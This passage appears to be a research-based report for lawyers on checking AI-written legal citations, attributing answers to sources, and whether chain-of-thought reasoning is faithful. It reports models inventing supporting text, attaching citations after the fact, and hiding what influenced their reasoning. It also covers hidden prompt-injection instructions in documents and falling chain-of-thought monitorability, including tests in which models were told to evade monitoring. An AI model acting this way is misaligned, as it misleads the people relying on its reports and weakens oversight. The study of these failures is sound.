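The models seem to accept a page if it's on the right topic. In one example, an opinion quotes a rule that courts must analyse statements in context, and Verma changed the page reference from 364 to 371, which discusses competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the new page and backed its verdict with a sentence that isn't on it. In about two-thirds of the errors it missed, GPT-5's explanation used wording such as "expressly states" or "explicitly says" for something the page doesn't contain. A lawyer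 who reads only the explanation would find these wrong verdicts convincing, which is a good reason to show the passage as well.

An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors without a language model. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were nowhere on the page. The search has to be strict, though, because the altered quotations in LePhantomCite differ from the originals by only a word or two. A search that tolerates small differences, like the Default Assistant's, could miss them.

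Verma also tried telling the models to check for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on topic. On court opinions, this raised the share of wrong pages GPT-5 caught from 55.5% to 68.8%, but also raised the share of valid citations it wrongly flagged from 11.6% to 16.9%. Under the original instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged the fewest valid citations (4.1%) but also caught the fewest wrong pages (36.5%).

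A wrong page is often a minor slip, since the case may support the claim a few pages earlier. Verma uses it as a stand-in for a more serious error, citing a real case on the right topic that doesn't support the claim. Some of the altered citations may also have been acceptable. Legal analysts who reviewed a small sample agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so the models' true scores may be slightly higher.

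### Claims that nearly match a decision

A checker can also read the whole opinion. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this with PARCEL, a set of 3,396 claims about recent decisions of the New York Court of Appeals. The claims imitate the short notes in brackets that lawyers put after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)". A language model wrote accurate claims from 85 decisions and then altered them. Some altered claims contradict the decision, such as by reversing the outcome or presenting a dissent as the majority's view. Others add something it doesn't mention, such as a precedent it never cites.

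The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 97% of the claims correctly, and all but one reached at least 90%. Overall, the models accepted 4.3% of the contradicted claims as supported, but 15.4% of the claims that the decision didn't address. Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly half of these unaddressed claims. To reject a contradicted claim, a model has to find the sentence that conflicts with it, whereas rejecting an unaddressed claim requires checking that no sentence supports it. Invented precedents were hardest, with an average accuracy of 72%.

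Demir and Canbaz examined the claims that at least six models got wrong and found that models often relied on law from their training data. One claim described an appeal as "involving leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The decision cites the traffic law only by section number, and many models marked the claim as supported because they had learned from training what the section covers. The benchmark counts this as an error, but a New York lawyer might well accept the description, so some of the errors may reflect a strict definition of support. Relying on training data is still risky in a checker, because the model can also fill gaps with law that the court never applied.

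These scores are much better than Verma's, but the tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. Gemini 3 Flash may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to extract sample claims from real briefs and it seems to have written the test claims too.

### The odds for a whole brief

How much a checker helps depends on how many errors the draft contains. In a comparison that *Commit or Abstain?* cites, Liu and colleagues measured errors in drafts from eight generations of ChatGPT, each of which had been the default model for free users at some point. They reconstructed 92 drafting requests from real filings that contained false citations, gave the requests to each model, and checked more than 8,000 resulting citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

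About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. These figures count only invented cases and mismatched names, so the full error rates would be higher. Newer models also put more citations in each document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to check. OpenAI has since released newer models, so these results don't show how often its current models invent cases.

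If a checker catches 83% of faulty citations, about the same as GPT-5 with search tools, a brief with 40 citations would still have a 29% chance of containing at least one unflagged fault. This assumes that errors are independent and that each citation has a 5% chance of being faulty, though nobody knows the real rate in finished briefs. The chance that any one citation is faulty and unflagged is then 0.05 × 0.17, or 0.0085. The chance that the brief contains no such citation is 0.9915⁴⁰, or about 0.71.

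Without the checker, the chance of at least one fault would be 87%, so the checker is well worth using. But a lawyer who files whatever it passes would still take a considerable risk. If only 1% of citations were faulty, the chance of an unflagged fault would fall to about 7%.

The lawyer would also have to deal with false alarms. In Verma's test, GPT-5 wrongly flagged 14.4% of the valid citations in briefs. On average, 38 of the 40 citations here would be sound, so the lawyer would get five or six false alarms for fewer than two real faults. Precision looks better on LePhantomCite because nearly a quarter of its citations are faulty, far more than a careful lawyer's brief would contain.

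### When the checker and the writer make the same mistakes

If a second checker also caught 83% of faults and the two erred independently, the chance of an unflagged fault would fall from 29% to about 6%. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Their errors were correlated, more strongly for accurate models and for models from the same developer.

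*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models gave only about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Switching to a different kind of automatic grader may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models shared nearly all the confident errors of Jev, a model built for making decisions.

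Demir and Canbaz are more optimistic. In PARCEL, at least three of the seven models misjudged 290 claims, but all seven misjudged only eight, so they suggest combining several models, which would probably catch more errors than using one. But if the models had erred independently at their published rates, there would almost certainly be no claim that all seven misjudged.

These studies compare checkers with each other, but a lawyer also needs to know whether a model can catch mistakes made by the model that wrote the brief. There is little evidence on that. Gemini 3 Flash did very well on claims that it had apparently written itself, but it had been instructed to make those claims false. A model that misremembers a decision while drafting could easily approve the mistake later because it still misremembers the decision. The safest approach is to give as much of the work as possible to tools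 that don't depend on a model's memory, such as database look-ups and exact text searches. Another kind of check uses probes, which look for signs of invented names in the writing model's internal numbers.

The remaining comparisons require a person's judgment, but software can make them easier. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype for lawyers who use AI to summarise depositions, which are records of sworn testimony taken before trial. The prototype's nine transcripts average about 3,760 lines. A language model first extracts a list of facts from a transcript, each with its page and line numbers. The lawyer can then compare two summaries side by side. Facts in both summaries are green, facts in only one are blue or yellow, and a separate list shows facts that both left out. Clicking a fact's citation opens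 the relevant lines of testimony.

The prototype can also check a single summary. In one example, a summary describes a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The cited testimony gives the amount but doesn't say that it was for life insurance, so the prototype marks the citation as accurate but insufficient. The lawyer can read the cited lines and decide whether to find a better citation or change the sentence.

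The prototype still relies on language models for the checking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes the summaries and Claude 3 Haiku evaluates them. Both come from the same developer, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer share more errors. If the model that extracts the facts overlooks one, the list of omissions won't include it either. Farzi and colleagues present the prototype as a demonstration and report no test with lawyers, so it is unclear whether the colours and links help lawyers catch more errors.

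## Finding which source text produced the answer

The checks described so far compare a statement with a source. A statement can pass all of them even if the source had no effect on what the model wrote. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. A user asks for the capital of Germany, the search returns a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and the model answers "Berlin" and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and cited a document that happened to fit. The output is the same in both cases, and the citation is correct.

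Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalization. A source can also influence an answer without supporting it, because the model misread it. For the tenant's deposit and the appeals decision, there are four possibilities:

| | The decision influenced the answer | The decision had no influence |
|---|---|---|
| It supports the answer | The model took the rule from the decision | The model learned the rule in training and attached the decision |
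| It does not support the answer | The model misread the decision | The model attached a decision that doesn't fit |

A lawyer who reads the decision can tell which row applies, but not which column. Only a citation in the top left cell is faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition.

Models can answer many questions from memory. *CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) tested Qwen-3 8B, a small open model, on 200 questions that require facts from more than one document. The model answered 58% correctly with retrieved documents and 22% without them.

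### Deleting sentences at random

Deleting a source and rerunning the model tests how much that source influenced the answer, but doing this for every sentence in a long file takes many runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs far fewer.

Their software splits the documents into sentences. In each run, it keeps or deletes each sentence with equal probability, then computes how likely the model would be to write its original answer from the remaining sentences. The model doesn't have to generate a new answer, because the software can multiply the probabilities that the model gives to the original answer's tokens. In the researchers' tests, 32 runs were enough.

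Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a simple sum. The software therefore converts each probability p into a logit, which has no such limits:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

It then looks for one weight per sentence that predicts the logits:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is 1 if the first sentence stayed in and 0 if the software deleted it, and b is the predicted logit with every sentence deleted. The weights are the influence scores. A standard statistical method called LASSO chooses b and the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

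average of (actual logit − predicted logit)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The first part penalises bad predictions. The second penalises large weights, with λ setting how strongly, and pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. Having so few nonzero weights is also why 32 runs can be enough for a much longer text. In one of the researchers' examples, the method picked out two influential sentences from 98.

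Suppose a model answers "The landlord must repay the whole deposit" from these four sentences:

1. The flat has two bedrooms.
2. The landlord missed the 30-day deadline.
3. A landlord who misses the deadline must repay the whole deposit.
4. The tenant has since moved to Ohio.

Six runs, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the original answer | Logit |
|---|---|---|
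| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 95.3% | 3.0 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| 1, 2 | 26.9% | −1.0 |
| 2, 3 | 95.3% | 3.0 |
| 3 | 73.1% | 1.0 |
| 1, 4 | 4.7% | −3.0 |

The first two rows differ only in sentence 2. Removing it lowers the logit from 3 to 1, so sentence 2 gets a weight of 2. The second and last rows differ only in sentence 3, which gets a weight of 4. Sentences 1 and 4 get zero, and b is −3. For the full text, the formula predicts −3 + 2 + 4 = 3, which matches the first row. LASSO's penalty would make the two weights slightly smaller, and the formula rarely fits real documents this closely.

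Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how far the answer's probability fell. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random deletions. On three datasets and two small open models, ContextCite matched or beat several alternatives, including one that scored sentences by how similar their meaning was to the answer's.

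Influence scores can also expose a source that should have had no influence. The researchers hid instructions in documents to hijack the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first more than 95% of the time. When a model refused to summarise an encyclopedia article about a town in New York, ContextCite traced the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. A check for support would not have helped here, because a refusal contains no claim that a source could support.

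### A cheaper method based on attention

With 32 runs, ContextCite takes about 32 times as much computation as producing the answer. The runs can happen in parallel, and one set covers every sentence in the answer, but the total is still large for a tool that handles thousands of questions a day.

A method that takes less computation uses the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Attention consists of many units called heads, more than a thousand in Llama-3.1-8B, and each head gives its own weight to every earlier token. Averaging these weights across heads identifies the influential text well in some models and badly in others, partly because many heads give high weight to text that has little to do with the answer.

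Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore measured how useful each head is. Their method, AT2, scores a source s like this:

score(s) = θ₁a₁(s) + θ₂a₂(s) + … + θₘaₘ(s)

Here a₁(s) is the attention that the first head gives to the source while the model writes the statement, and θ₁ is the weight given to that head. To find the θ values, the researchers ran 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 training examples and chose the values that best predicted the effects of those deletions. This takes about 64,000 runs, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run.

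On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, AT2's scores were about as accurate as those from many deletions for each answer, even though plain averaging did poorly on Phi. Training AT2 on general examples worked about as well as training it on the kind of task used in the test. AT2 can miss effects that depend on several pieces of text together. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) points out that fast methods of this kind don't guarantee accuracy, and presents one that does, which was tested on a model with about a billion parameters.

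A lawyer using a chat window can't run any of these methods. ContextCite needs the model's token probabilities and AT2 needs its attention weights, so the vendor would have to build the methods into the product.

### Repeated sources and remembered facts

Legal sources repeat each other. If two decisions state the same rule, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so a test that deletes one source at a time detects no influence from either. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes this as a structural weakness of such tests. Jain and Vedam measured it on 51 questions for which the search had found two supporting passages. In 13.7% of them, the answer stayed correct when either passage was deleted but became wrong when both were.

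ContextCite works somewhat better because its random deletions sometimes remove both copies. If either copy alone is enough to produce the answer, each gets about half of their combined effect. But each copy's share shrinks quickly as the number of copies grows. With five, it is about a sixteenth, which a user could easily overlook.

Facts the model learned in training have a similar effect. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared influence scores from ContextCite and three other methods before and after training a model on some of the passages. On Llama 3 8B, the two sets of rankings had an overlap of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A passage that mattered before training could score near zero once the model had learned its content.

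Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure because the passage still supports the answer. But the low score correctly measures the passage's influence, since the model would now write the same thing without it. A low score can also mean that the passage is irrelevant, yet a famous case like *Miranda* could score near zero in a memo that describes it perfectly. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) look for signs of memorised documents in the model's internal state, but their method can't confirm which source a particular answer used.

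ContextCite can also miss a source when a sentence in the answer depends on an earlier one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence follows from the first, and the first stays in place during the test. Deleting the source of the birth date may therefore barely affect the second sentence. The conclusion of a legal memo usually depends on earlier sentences in the same way, so it could appear to have no source.

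### Testing for citations attached afterwards

Wallat and colleagues devised a test that needs no access to the model's internals. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a document the model hadn't cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. The added phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so a model that cites documents for their content should not cite the document because of it.

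They tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. When they added the phrase to a random document, the model cited that document 12% of the time. The rate was 57% for documents that the search had returned but the model hadn't cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages count only answers in which the phrase appeared again.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that the original lacked, running the same documents without the planted words. The control mattered for documents that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. After planting, the model cited 79% to 90% of these documents somewhere in its new answer, but it cited 100% of them in the control, so the high rate after planting is not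 evidence that the planted words caused the citations.

Their main measure avoids this problem by planting words only in retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited for the claim. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still there.

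The citation moved to the planted words in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one in seven, which fits two of the three sets. Across all three, the figure is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. Wallat and colleagues found 57%, but the two studies used different models and counted cases differently, so the drop doesn't show that models have improved.

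Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other developers had built from the same Qwen model, using training that rewarded correct final answers. None of the agents' citations were significantly better than the original model's on any of the four sets, and R-Search did 3 points worse on the web text. The study was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to search.

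The result shows that matching words can lead a model to cite a passage, but it doesn't show where the answer came from. The model could have taken Ledger's name from the Ledger article both times and put the wrong citation number after the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the planted words are in the passage, so citing it might count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often that interpretation applies, and it seems generous in the Joker example, since four words in a cartoon summary don't support a claim about a film.

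### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it answered simple factual questions. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied some of the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text, from one run into the other. If this made the model more or less likely to begin a citation, the copied numbers played a part in the decision.

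For "What is the capital of Uganda?", an early part of the model in effect marks "Uganda" as a name that appears in both the document and the question. Later parts combine this signal with others before the citation appears. Although the question was the same in both runs, changing the activations at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the citation.

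This suggests that the process that triggers a citation can run in parallel with the one that produces the answer, and can rely partly on matching names. Another result supports this. When the researchers amplified the parts of the model involved in citing by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. But they studied one small model on short questions and didn't trace how it produced the answers, so the two processes may overlap more than these results suggest. A legal research tool that collects quotes before writing may also work quite differently.

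### Matching an answer to training data

If an answer didn't come from the retrieved documents, it may have come from the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches this data for exact matches to text in the answer. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit that publishes its training data. For the largest model it covers, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

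OLMoTrace first finds the longest word sequences in the answer that also appear in the training data. This is quick because the developers sorted the data in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. OLMoTrace keeps the sequences least likely to occur by chance, which tend to be long and contain unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by relevance to the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer. In one example, the user clicks on a sentence saying the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair and sees web pages with the same words.

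The developers warn that users shouldn't treat the matching documents as causes of the answer, or as support for it. Thousands of court opinions say that summary judgment is appropriate when there is "no genuine dispute as to any material fact". A model that writes this phrase may have learned it from all of them together, and deleting any one from the training data would probably change nothing. Proving that a document influenced the answer would require retraining the model without it, which is far too expensive. Influence functions, which estimate this effect mathematically, are also impractical for training data with trillions of tokens.

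A source text can influence an answer even when the two don't match, because models often reword what they learn. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with changed variable names. Each new name interrupted the match, and for longer passages the true source no longer ranked first. A paraphrased holding would cause the same problem. OLMoTrace is still useful for finding text that a model has copied, but only if the model's developer provides the training data.

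### When a lawyer needs to know about influence

In a legal brief, it is usually enough that the cited source supports the answer. The court will want to know whether the decision states the rule and is still good law. For that purpose, it makes no difference whether the model found the rule in the decision or learned it in training. Lawyers also sometimes reach a conclusion before looking for authority, and this doesn't make the authority weaker.

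Someone checking an answer may need to know which texts influenced it, as well as which it cites. Suppose opposing counsel sends a privileged letter by mistake, and a paralegal uploads it with the rest of the file. The AI-written memo may cite only proper sources, and cite them accurately, but the firm still needs to know whether the letter shaped the advice. It would also need to check for the influence of evidence that a judge has excluded, or of a document in which the other side has hidden instructions to the model. Tracing influence also helps with repeated errors. If a tool keeps getting the deposit rule wrong, its developer needs to find the passage it misreads, which may not be the one it cites.

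If the firm suspects one document, it can test it without ContextCite by removing the document, along with any copies or summaries of it, and asking the question again. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, answers can differ even when the documents are the same, so the firm should ask the question several times both with and without the document. If the advice changes only when the document is missing, the document probably influenced it. If the advice stays the same, the document probably wasn't needed for the conclusion, although another document in the file may contain the same information.

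## The reasoning a model writes out

Language models often give better answers if they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A model typically writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so the model can solve a hard problem in smaller parts. Many newer models write out steps automatically, in a separate block of text before the answer.

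In the earlier debt collection example, a model might write that the debtor last paid in June 2019, that the plaintiff had four years to sue, and that the lawsuit filed in March 2024 is therefore late. A lawyer can check the date, the rule and the arithmetic, but this doesn't show how the model reached its conclusion. The model could have reached it some other way and then written a sensible calculation to support it, much as it can add a citation after the fact.

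Users may not see the actual chain of thought. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the visible text is a summary of Claude's reasoning, and that many models return no reasoning text by default. Developers receive the reasoning as encrypted blocks, according to Anthropic's support pages. In a 2025 version of its documentation, Anthropic adds that a different model writes the summary. A lawyer who opens Claude's reasoning may therefore be reading another model's summary of it, which can leave out details.

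### Four conditions for an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that written reasoning explains an answer only if it meets four conditions. The table illustrates them with the late lawsuit.

| Condition | What it requires | How the debt example could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a step would change the answer | The model answers "late" whatever payment date it writes down |
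| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the written steps | The model copies "late" from a note in the file and writes a calculation to match |
| Completeness | The steps include every critical factor | The calculation matters, but so does the debtor's name, which the model leaves out |
| Soundness | The steps meet the standards of good reasoning | The model adds three years instead of four |

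The paper is inconsistent about soundness. It calls the four conditions jointly necessary, but also says that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can reason badly. If a model wrongly adds three years and writes that step down, its written reasoning is faithful but unsound. Soundness therefore concerns whether the conclusion is right more than why the model reached it.

Most of the evidence in the paper comes from earlier experiments. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the position and gave other reasons for the option the model had picked.

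Other failures are less misleading. A model may write that the long side of a triangle is 16 cm and then, without comment, use the correct 13 cm in the next step. In another experiment, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum from the rough size of the numbers, while another part did exact addition. When they asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. Barez and colleagues consider such an account incomplete but not false.

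Gaps in a model's written reasoning may have a common cause. A language model carries out many computations in parallel, and several of them may lead to the same answer. A written account goes through one step at a time, so it usually leaves out some of those computations.

Researchers often overlook the possibility that a model's written reasoning isn't a true account of its computation. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, the latest from June 2025. In 21.7% of them, the method or the safety argument relied on the written reasoning being accurate in this sense. The share was 40% in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and 23% in law and finance (3 of 13). They conclude that this reliance is more common in high-stakes fields. The medical figure supports this, but the figure for law and finance is close to the average, and a single paper would change it by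 about eight points.

### Hint tests

Researchers usually test written reasoning by planting a hint in the question. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, describes a careful version of the test. The researchers start with questions that the model answers correctly, add a hint that points to a wrong answer, and ask again. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because the hint clearly influenced those answers. A second language model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

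score = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

If a hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 20 of them, the score is 40%.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported scores of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chua and Evans, using their own hints, got 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning, so such training seems to help. But DeepSeek-R1's two scores are 20 points apart, so readers can learn little about a model from a single percentage unless they know which hints the researchers used and how they judged the reasoning.

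Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 open models 498 questions with six kinds of hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and checked the reasoning and the final answer separately for mentions of the hint. In 10,506 cases, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The hint was mentioned only in the reasoning in 55.4% of these cases, in both the reasoning and the answer in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. Models differed widely. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning texts but in none of its 819 answers. Someone who reads only the answer can therefore miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning.

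These figures probably make the reasoning look more open than it was. Young searched for keywords, including "source" and "pattern", which can easily appear in a long text for other reasons. Even reasoning that does mention the professor may not say that the professor's opinion decided the answer. For professor hints, the keyword search found a mention about 97% of the time, but a related study by Young that used a language model as the judge rated only 54% of the reasoning as faithful. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any that the model would have given without it.

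### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. They repeated the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80% of the reasoning left out the hint. They then checked whether that reasoning had still affected the answer.

In one check, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. In many settings, this happened with more than 20% of the texts that had left out the hint, and in one with 60%. Another check separated two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. In these formulas, P is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer:

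direct effect = P(question with hint, original reasoning) − P(question without hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(question without hint, reasoning written after the hint) − P(question without hint, original reasoning)

For professor hints, the indirect effect was above zero in all three small models. The reasoning carried some of the hint's influence to the answer without mentioning the hint.

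Suppose a legal file contains a note saying that a senior partner expects the landlord to win. The model's reasoning doesn't mention the note. It focuses on the landlord's best evidence and concludes that the landlord will win. The arguments about that evidence may have affected the answer, so the reasoning can satisfy the conditions of relevance and dependence. It still fails the completeness condition, because the lawyer doesn't learn why the model chose those arguments. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a low hint score doesn't make the reasoning worthless, but the lawyer would still want to know about the note.

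Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many chains of thought for each question. For one model given professor hints, at least one of 16 chains mentioned the hint nearly 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the model had omitted the hint for brevity. But a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its attempts would reach about the same figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89), and a lawyer normally reads only one attempt. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata.

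The automatic judge also did poorly when compared with human labels. It found 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated some of their other checks on texts that contained no hint words, and the results held. The sampling result still depends on the judge, which has 16 chances to report a mention that isn't there when there are 16 attempts.

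Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model needed it to perform well. A model can probably recall what *Miranda* decided without writing anything first, so a paragraph of reasoning about the case may have little effect on its answer. But to add up interest on a debt with a dozen part payments, the model has to keep track of intermediate totals, and the obvious way is to write them down.

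### The newest models

The hint scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 are several model generations old. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests on Anthropic's later models, because Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought of models such as Claude Fable 5. The companies mostly publish about monitorability, meaning how well a person or program can detect a model's misbehaviour by reading its reasoning. Monitorability is related to faithfulness, but reasoning that exposes a bad plan can still leave out other influences on the answer.

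In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra compared with its earlier models, according to The Stack's article *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast, a news site, links the drop to recurrent depth, a design in which the model repeats internal computations and leaves less legible traces. OpenAI says its findings so far come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring.

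Training can make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. If developers reward reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to write it without changing what it does. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. The report does not measure how often the reasoning behind a legal answer is faithful.

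### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a legal version of this kind of test. They kept the facts of a case the same, changed the legal authority the model had to apply, and checked whether the verdict changed.

In one example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent. The model must first decide whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. It then gets the same facts and must decide whether they violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3.

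The researchers tested seven open models on about 30 cases per model and condition. Besides the human rights cases, they used US Supreme Court opinions and asked the model whether a case belonged to an area such as criminal procedure. They also used confidentiality agreements and asked whether the contract contained a particular obligation. In a fourth test, the model read an excerpt citing a precedent and chose the matching holding from five options. The researchers then replaced the precedent's name with "Doe v. Roe".

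The models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of their answers. The instructions told them to name one, so this mostly shows that they followed instructions. Verdicts changed far less often:

| Material | What the researchers swapped | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases and Supreme Court opinions | Convention article or area of law | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Contractual obligation | 43% to 50% |
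| Excerpts with five possible holdings | Name of the precedent | 0% to 22% |

The figures in the table don't prove Sadhu and colleagues' conclusion that naming an authority is weak evidence that the verdict depends on it. Many verdicts should stay the same when one authority is swapped for another. The same facts can violate both articles or neither. In the test with five holdings, the rest of the excerpt stayed the same, so a good lawyer would usually have picked the same holding without knowing the case's name.

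The researchers therefore also looked at cases where the correct answers to the two questions differ. A perfect model would change its verdict every time. The models did so in 21% to 53% of the human rights cases, 33% to 67% of the Supreme Court cases and 50% to 67% of the contracts.

Even so, a model can apply the right article and simply get the answer wrong. Suppose it is right with probability a on each question and its mistakes are independent. Its verdict changes if it gets both questions right, or if it gets both wrong, so the probability of a change is:

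a² + (1 − a)²

With 80% accuracy, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. The next table applies the formula to each model's published accuracy and compares the result with how often the verdict changed.

| Model | Human rights: expected → observed | Supreme Court: expected → observed | Contracts: expected → observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80% → 48% | 72% → 33% | 64% → 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% → 52% | 61% → 37% | 61% → 67% |
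| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% → 53% | 87% → 52% | 51% → 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50% → 21% | 61% → 47% | 61% → 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 56% → 43% | 72% → 67% | 64% → 67% |

On contracts, ordinary mistakes explain the whole shortfall, so that test gives no reason to think the models ignored the obligation in question. On the other two sets, every model changed its verdict less often than its mistakes would predict, sometimes by more than 30 points. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the verdict depends largely on the facts, whichever authority the model names. A model might, for example, tend to find a violation whenever the facts sound bad. The comparison is rough, because the accuracy figures come from a different sample and the models may have been worse at the swapped-in question.

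Some of the changes may have nothing to do with law. Just rewording the question about Article 8 changed 14% to 23% of verdicts.

The samples are too small to rank the models. The contract comparison uses only 10 to 12 cases per model, and even with 30 cases a figure can easily be off by 15 points. Most of the models had 8 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and none was a frontier model. The largest, Llama-3.3-70B, changed 77% of its verdicts on the Supreme Court opinions but only 40% on the human rights cases. A model specially trained in legal reasoning showed no consistent advantage, although the researchers had to reconstruct it from incomplete public files. The models also often followed false instructions planted in the case facts.

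### Reasons as justification

One reply is that the law has never required people to give faithful explanations. Judges and lawyers may reach a conclusion before they find the reasons for it, and an appeals court normally examines the judge's stated reasons, not the thinking that led to the decision. If a model's reasoning cites the right rule and applies it properly to the facts, a lawyer can judge it on its merits, like a draft opinion.

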